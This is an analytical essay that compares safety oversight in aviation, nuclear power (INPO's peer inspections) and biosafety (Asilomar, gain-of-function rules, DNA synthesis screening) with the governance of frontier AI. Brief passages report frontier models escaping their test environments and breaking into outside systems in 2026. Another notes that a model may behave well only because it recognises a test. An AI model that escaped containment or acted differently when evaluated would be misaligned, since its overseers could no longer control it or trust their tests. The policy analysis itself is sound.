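Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. It also told the FAA to have manufacturers document certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA issued guidance to carry out that instruction in 2024, nearly four years later. The agency still considers it infeasible to quantify the chance of pilot error, so it relies on specialists and, in complex cases, on tests such as simulator sessions.

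Better design reviews could not prevent manufacturing errors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA capped production and sent more inspectors. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates for individual aircraft, a task the agency had taken over after the 2018 and 2019 MAX crashes.

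Brundage and colleagues see the case as support for independent AI auditors, and warn that overseers who lack expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps".

### Why competition did less damage

Aviation has also been cautious about AI. Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* notes that AI already helps predict when aircraft need maintenance but is far from guiding them. Certification probably explains much of this caution. A manufacturer that put a poorly understood AI system in control of an aircraft could not get permission to sell it, and so would not beat its rivals to market.

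Passengers also put pressure on the industry to be safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that commercial flying was viable only if people thought it was safe, so the industry's interests were well aligned with the public's. In terms of the earlier payoff example, airlines face both a large penalty for skipping the test and the risk of losing customers.

The 737 MAX shows the limits of this explanation. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft, and wanted to save airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Competition did lower standards in a part of the design that the regulator did not properly examine.

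*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition to release new models has also given AI companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as ignoring instructions, but less so for helping with cyberattacks.

### What AI developers could copy

| Obstacle | What helped aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
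|---|---|---|
| Practices go out of date | Designs stay in service for decades | New models appear within months or weeks |
| Nobody agrees on a limit | Accident records gave a starting point | Severe accidents are too few to give one |
| Failures stay hidden | Crashes are public and leave physical evidence | The developer may hold the only evidence |
| Rivals skip the practice | No certificate, no sales | No general licence to build or sell a model |
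| Customers do not punish carelessness | Passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe | The victims are often not customers |

Filing differences would be the easiest mechanism to copy. A developer could join the planned Standards Authority, adopt its cyberattack test and publish every point on which its own version was stricter or weaker. If it gave its model ten attempts at each puzzle instead of twenty, rivals and customers would know. Filing differences needs no licensing authority, and a developer can update its list with each model. But without an equivalent of Article 33, a developer could file a long list of weaker rules and lose nothing unless large customers refused to buy from it.

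Confidential reporting could also start without a regulator, and it suits failures that nobody outside the company can see. NASA (2021) has presented its system as a model for other fields. AI engineers would need a different protection, because they have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal. Developers would have to promise in employment contracts not to punish good-faith reports. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, but a report about an unusual training method might point to one company, or even one team. The receiving body might have to hold such reports until it could combine several.

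The rule on single failures does not depend on the one-in-a-billion target. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to show that no single failure would let its model help with a severe attack. The model's refusals and the developer's monitoring would count as separate safeguards only if the developer could show that the same trick would not defeat both.

Investigation is harder to copy because somebody has to force a reluctant company to hand over its logs. Developers could agree in advance to preserve them and admit an outside team after certain incidents, but a company could still break the agreement when the evidence was most damaging. Certification depends even more on public authority because, although developers can write an AI equivalent of DO-178C themselves, only a government can keep an uncertified model off the market.

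## How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

Certification can keep badly designed machines off the market, but it doesn't ensure that companies run well-designed ones safely. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake eighteen months earlier, but no warning had reached Three Mile Island.

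The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected every commercial plant. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident for the president, wanted strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Zack Pate of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) quotes the commission's reasoning that obeying government rules does not by itself make a plant safe. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, two months after the commission reported. An industry committee had recommended such a body, according to an account in a National Academies volume.

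INPO is a non-profit organisation funded by its members, who also sit on its board. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start.

### Why one accident would hurt them all

Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that draws on more than a hundred interviews, that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before 1979. Executives learned from the accident at Three Mile Island that year that the public would not distinguish between careful and careless operators. A second accident might end the whole industry, so a utility in Georgia had good reason to care how a utility in Illinois trained its staff. Rees argues that the companies united against the threat from the industry's own unsafe members.

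Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to inspect one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of compensating the victims of a large accident at any one plant. The commentator Jack Devanney describes this as a "suicide pact" that made the owners one another's insurers.

This resembles the version of the payoff example in which one accident hurts every company. In that version, each company's main problem is a lack of reliable information about the others, and INPO's inspections provide that information.

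### Standards, inspections and grades

INPO begins with written performance objectives, which it develops with its members. They now cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance and training, and are often stricter than the law. Inspectors judge how well a plant meets them rather than simply ticking off a list.

The fullest public description of an inspection comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, each site went through the following process every two years:

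1. The inspectors spent two weeks analysing data from the plant.
2. A team of about 20 people then spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They also watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator.
3. The team took about a week to write and review its report, and sometimes another to go through it with INPO's president.
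4. The plant received a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and had to say how it would fix each problem.
5. INPO passed on useful lessons to the other plants without naming the one it had inspected.

The borrowed inspectors know the work and take new ideas home. INPO also matches industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't do. Since 2021, it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits and given weak plants more attention. According to INPO's chapter in NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, and it expected utilities to lend about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

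Each year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner with a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants that got a 1. Chief executives sometimes offered to lend people to a struggling plant, since its problems threatened them too.

The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2010. INPO can also take a complaint to a utility's board and ultimately suspend its membership.

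INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, and members avoid using them in lawsuits. If INPO finds a violation that a utility must report to the NRC, it makes sure the NRC hears of it. But people who live near a plant can't see its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

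### What INPO could not do at Peach Bottom

INPO gained much of its authority from a case in which its warnings had failed for more than two years. In December 1984, its inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric. A year later they gave it a 5. Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately. After the next inspection, INPO raised the grade only to a 4.

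On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. In later interviews, staff described rubber-band fights, video games and at least one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate set out this history in a letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on behalf of Philadelphia Electric.

According to Pate's letter, the tip came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They complained to management without success and then went to the NRC. The oil spill commission says instead that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's account is more convincing because he was closer to the events and credited the engineers even though he had reason to credit INPO. The commission also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach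 Bottom kept running after it got one.

INPO became much more effective once the plant was closed and the company needed permission to restart it. An industry panel criticised the recovery plan for not dealing with failures at headquarters. Pate wrote to the board that managers had tried to blame the operators. He separately asked the company's chief executive to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities learned to take INPO seriously.

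The NRC's own warnings had not worked either, even after its chairman met privately with Philadelphia Electric's chief executive in November 1986. An order to stop running the plant finally changed the company's behaviour. METR's assessors inside Anthropic are in roughly the position INPO was in before that order. They can see a great deal and tell management what is wrong, but no regulator has a clear power to act on what they find.

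Self-regulation may also tempt a regulator to do less. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), from a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and left the industry to regulate itself. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the NRC's chairman has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The chairman also calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. If NRC inspectors visit less often, they may be slower to notice when INPO's warnings fail.

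### WANO's weaker hold

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of operators to review one another's plants. WANO's *Our history* lists more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

WANO has less power over its members than INPO does because no world regulator can close a plant that ignores it, and its members do not all depend on one insurer. Foreign plants in WANO's Atlanta region voluntarily follow INPO's policy on poor performers. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant belonged to WANO, but membership did not prevent the 2011 accident. American export controls have also reduced what INPO can share abroad, and similar controls could easily limit an international body for AI.

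The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) shows that political rivals can exchange safety information for decades. American, Russian and Chinese operators all belong to it, but they share lessons about running power stations and don't have to reveal how their countries build weapons. Governments would find it harder to separate safety from military secrets when testing an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

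### How much credit INPO deserves

American plants have improved a great deal since INPO's early years. The table uses figures from INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that it produces, and a scram is an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% (typical plant) | Above 91% (median) |
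| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

Performance was still near record levels at the end of 2024, although scrams had risen in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO admits that its goal of halving serious operating problems from their 2021 level is proving hard to reach.

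These numbers come from INPO, and every American nuclear utility joined it, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but such results depend on what the modellers assume would have happened without INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit, perhaps out of modesty or tact towards the companies that pay for INPO.

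Most of the figures also measure reliability and worker safety, not the risk of a meltdown. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. About 100 reactors over 45 years make roughly 4,500 reactor-years, so by the earlier 3/n rule, the record shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,500 per reactor-year. At that upper limit, the 94 reactors counted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* would have a meltdown about every 16 years. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show that.

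The industry also had at least one near miss. In 2002, more than twenty years after it began inspecting itself, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and made every American plant act on the lessons.

INPO probably helped. It gave utilities a way to learn from one another, which they had lacked, and several of the improvements are in areas its inspectors examine. The evidence does not show how much it contributed, or whether it would have achieved much without the NRC.

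### What AI scholars borrow from nuclear history

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology focus more on bombs and treaties than on power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

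Writers on domestic regulation borrow the most practical ideas. They suggest that developers show in advance that risks are below a set limit, be overseen by one outside body, and decide before an accident which events they must report. Some also look to nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

A more popular proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics reply that inspectors can count uranium but can't easily find software, that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead its development. They also say there is less agreement about the dangers of AI than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some researchers therefore propose controlling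 advanced chips, which would play the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls. But open-weight models, which have no direct nuclear equivalent, could undermine such controls.

Hatz defends the analogy between nuclear technology and AI even where the two differ, because failures can also be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to an American standard for AI.

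The critics' arguments count mostly against copying the treaties. An industry body like INPO does not have to find hidden programmes, because its members have agreed to let it in. The speed of AI development is also a problem for such a body, since a new model may replace the old one before a six-week inspection is over. It would therefore need assessors who stay inside the company, as METR's now do at Anthropic.

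Mengesha points out that nuclear institutions built trust over decades, often after accidents, while AI developers would have to build it before a disaster. They could immediately copy the International Atomic Energy Agency's common scale for classifying incidents, so that nobody has to argue during a crisis about what "serious" means.

### Which conditions an AI industry body would need

The utilities cooperated because they shared a loss. AI developers have some of the same incentive, since the incidents of 2026 affected several of them. But if one company's model causes a disaster, a rival may gain its customers. Developers will behave more like the utilities if they expect the public or lawmakers to punish all of them for one company's accident.

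Nuclear utilities could let in one another's inspectors more easily because they competed little. In 1979 most American utilities had a region to themselves, and regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work through their prices. An engineer who learned a better way to maintain a pump could not use it to take another utility's customers. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might see training methods worth billions. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that oil companies worry more about antitrust law than regulated utilities do, and AI developers are closer to the oil companies in this respect.

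This obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Some utilities now compete but still share safety information through INPO, while keeping market data private. An AI body could also use permanent staff and independent evaluators instead of inspectors borrowed from rival developers. It would lose some expertise and much of the exchange of ideas, but rivals would not see each other's secrets. Developers could copy the private meeting of chief executives almost unchanged, as long as they discussed only safety and not launch dates or prices.

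Nuclear plants use similar technology, so a lesson from one can help another. Frontier AI models are probably similar enough for this too, since several escaped their test environments in the same year. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations ranks its event reports by importance, and members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels. An AI body with the same rule could have required every developer to check its test environments after the first escape.

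The condition an AI industry body would need most is **somebody who can stop an unsafe operator**. American developers don't need a licence, but the government has sometimes blocked their models anyway. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on criteria it had not specified. Without knowing the criteria, developers can't prepare to meet them, and an industry body can't warn a member that it is about to fail. If the government published its criteria, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have backing closer to what the NRC gave INPO.

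Insurance could do part of the same job. In the payoff example, a company gains $20 million by skipping the cyberattack test, so an insurer could remove the incentive to skip it by charging untested companies an extra premium of more than $20 million. This works for reactors because federal rules require their owners to carry insurance. An AI developer could decline to buy a policy unless the law or its customers required it.

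The oil spill commission thought it important for an industry safety body to keep its distance from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation, and an industry representative told the commission that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". INPO does not campaign for nuclear power. An AI standards body should likewise leave lobbying to the companies that fund it.

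Newcomers would still have to join, which is becoming a problem even for INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. Young AI companies could give a similar answer, particularly if the standards were designed for the staff and budget of an established developer.

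## How biosafety rules spread and where they did not

Airlines and nuclear operators wrote many of their rules after accidents. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different species had no accident to study, so they wrote rules when they could only guess at the size of the risk. AI developers face the same difficulty with the worst harms their models could cause.

### A pause that scientists called themselves

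Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers assemble from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. As *Trust in Science* explains, nobody knew how the new combinations would behave inside a living organism. Researchers worried most about genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and about sequences from cancer-causing viruses.

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described his work on a monkey tumour virus at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. About eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. On 26 July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to refrain voluntarily from giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and from linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and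 Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, pioneers of gene cloning, also signed the letter.

Researchers largely observed the pause, but conditions were unusually favourable. The pause covered two narrow kinds of experiment that few laboratories could do, nobody was selling a product yet, and a meeting to decide what would replace it was only seven months away. A scientist who broke the pause would also have had to publish the result to get credit for it, whereas an AI company can profit from a model without revealing its training methods.

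The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 140 participants, most of them biologists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and stronger biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

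The conference largely set aside the alteration of human beings and the deliberate misuse of biology, although the press was already discussing "human genetic engineering", a term that *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces through the debates of the time. This narrow agenda made agreement possible within four days, but it also postponed the question of misuse, which has proved much harder to settle.

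### Rules attached to research money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principle into detailed Guidelines in June 1976. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, the Guidelines allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to maintain the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that claim with about 300 million bacteria, none of which maintained the foreign DNA. A single millilitre of culture can hold more bacteria than that, but nobody can run 300 million independent trials on an AI model as easily.

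NIH could not make law, but it could withdraw grants, and few universities could afford to lose them. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to comply. This was already becoming important, because Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before the Guidelines came out. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have bound everyone, but passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted an ordinance that applied the Guidelines to companies in the city as well.

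NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, which NIH scientists reported in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus failed to infect mice. Most routine gene cloning now needs no special approval. The scientists of 1974 did not have that evidence when they stopped, and the restrictions delayed most of the work by a few years at most, so the later findings do not necessarily show that they overreacted.

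### Four levels and an advisory manual

Modern laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels:

| Level | Typical organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and protective clothing, with work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, and a safety cabinet for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors, all open work in cabinets |
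| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets |

The biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, so growing a bacterium in large amounts may require a higher level than examining a small sample.

The main American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH and has been in use since 1984. It is advisory, and universities follow it mostly because funders and their own safety committees expect them to. But laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins must by law register with the federal government and accept inspections.

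An international standard, ISO 35001, followed only in 2019. It describes how an organisation should manage biological risk, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing hazards and reviewing performance, but it does not assign organisms to biosafety levels. Two laboratories can therefore follow the standard and still handle the same bacterium differently. The EU's code of practice gives AI developers similar freedom.

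### Fifteen years of disputes over dangerous research

Biosafety levels specify how a laboratory should contain an experiment, but not whether anyone should do it. That question became urgent in 2011, when two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought such work would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that the published method would help an attacker.

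In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Only a handful of projects went through that review, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Americans argued over whether others should have. Senator Rand Paul accused NIH of having supported gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, one of NIH's institute directors, denied it. They disagreed partly because Paul used "gain-of-function" in its broad sense and Fauci used the official definition.

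The Biden administration wrote a wider policy in 2024. The day before it was to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and suspend research that might be dangerous. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that the authorities suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

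- It seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The outcomes include making an organism spread more easily, changing which hosts it infects, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct pathogen.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", for instance for public health, farming or the economy.

Research with only the potential to meet these conditions may still receive funding after an independent board reviews it. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no figure for this or for a substantial risk. Suppose experts see a 2% chance that an experiment will make a bacterium spread more easily. One university could call that a substantial risk and drop the project, another could call it non-trivial and send it for review, and a third could call it highly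 unlikely and proceed. Reviewers should also weigh the possible medical benefit, according to a footnote, so two who agree on the danger may still classify the experiment differently.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

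Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens, an approach the government deliberately moved away from. Researchers can check a list quickly, but it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. A description of bad outcomes covers new organisms, but people keep arguing about what it means. AI policy involves a similar choice between a compute threshold, which is clear but misses efficient models, and a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", which can cover those models but is open to interpretation.

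The policy is better designed for enforcement. Researchers classify their own proposals, but each year the review board may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a violation, which would hurt most universities far more than New York's maximum fine would hurt a frontier developer. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions from 2025 continue until that guidance and the review board are in place.

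Laboratories that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to introduce similar oversight. Half a century after the NIH Guidelines, private research is still the main gap in oversight. The ban also excludes purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern.

### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA

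A laboratory can order DNA online by submitting the sequence it wants. Responsible suppliers first compare the sequence with those of regulated pathogens, then check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order anything flagged. An early industry code, which five German companies began drafting in 2008, relied on experts to examine the closest match for each order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how this labour became expensive as the price of DNA fell.

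Five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen orders in a common way. It now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Benefits of membership include a shared database of regulated pathogens and a channel for reporting suspicious orders. The interviews in *Screening State of Play* suggest that new suppliers find exchanging information especially useful, though most of the companies interviewed were already members.

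Non-members can undercut members. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking customers. That is about 2% of the price of a £50 gene, and it would be almost 10% if the price fell to £10. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that some customers prefer suppliers that deliver faster and ask fewer questions, and that there is no agreed way to verify whether a supplier screens effectively. A company that screens carelessly can therefore save money and still advertise its screening. An AI developer faces the same kind of disadvantage if it tests its models and its competitors don't.

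A market share of 80% also protects the public less than it seems to. If 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, a buyer who approached five suppliers at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that did not. The consortium's reporting channel helps only if a refused buyer approaches another member. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that suppliers also promise not to share customers' sequences with third parties, because the sequences may be trade secrets. This makes it harder to notice a buyer who divides a suspicious order among several companies.

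**No general American law requires suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.** Federal guidance from 2010 was voluntary, and a 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that from October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a verified system to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the systems, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a shift away from self-attestation.

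Privately funded buyers can still order from anyone. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither has become law. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments from *Science* in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that the 50-nucleotide limit leaves room for people to piece together short fragments. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

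International agreement is weaker still. An ISO standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that strict rules in one country may send customers to cheaper foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Much depends on whether the American rule covers everything sold to American customers, because a rule for domestic suppliers alone would give foreign suppliers that skip screening an advantage in that market.

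Many of the companies that pay to screen DNA orders want a law requiring it. In June, heads of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is more telling because they would have to obey the law, whereas the AI companies were asking another industry to guard against a danger that their own models may increase.

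The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its strategy, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), also aims to keep attackers from working out which suppliers might let an order through. But certification under the new policy requires a public list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where to buy, and anyone can see which companies are missing from it.

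### How the obstacles compare with those in AI

| Obstacle | In biology | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contested definitions | A 15-year dispute over "gain of function" | No agreement on "AGI" or on which models to cover |
| Hazardous information | A published method may help an attacker | So may a published test task |
| Rare harms | Experiments could measure some of the early risks | A model may behave well only because it recognises the test |
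| Competition | Suppliers that skip screening are cheaper and faster | Developers that skip tests can launch sooner |
| Leverage over those who refuse | A public funder can withdraw grants | Most developers rely on investors and customers |

Funding, the last row, probably explains the most. Biologists accepted the NIH Guidelines quickly because the same agency wrote the rules and paid for much of the research. No public body finances frontier AI on that scale. The closest equivalent is government purchasing, which the new DNA policy uses indirectly by restricting which suppliers grant holders can buy from. A federal agency could likewise buy only AI models that had passed the cyberattack test, but a developer could refuse the test and keep its private customers.

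Biology regulators were also lucky that many of the early fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. They could start with strict rules and loosen them, which is much easier than tightening rules after an industry has grown up. AI companies already had large businesses when their models began breaking into outside systems in 2026. Those incidents make it harder to expect evidence as reassuring as that of the late 1970s, though they do not show that the worst predictions about AI are right.

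### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 policy loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. The company left the higher levels to be defined later. The levels follow the Asilomar principle that precautions should increase with the estimated danger.

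But a microbiologist usually knows which organism is in the tube before opening it. A developer has to build a model and test it to find out its level, and the test may miss something. Biosafety levels also keep an organism inside a building, whereas a company may sell a level 3 model to millions of people and rely on filters to stop dangerous uses. Government agencies wrote the biosafety levels for every laboratory, while Anthropic wrote its levels for itself and could later move them to an appendix.

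Biosafety levels also do not determine whether an experiment should happen at all. The altered bird flu viruses were in high-containment laboratories, and critics mainly questioned why anyone had made them. Safety levels for AI likewise specify how a developer should protect a model it has decided to build. The developer needs a separate rule for when to stop. In Anthropic's policy, that rule was the commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026.
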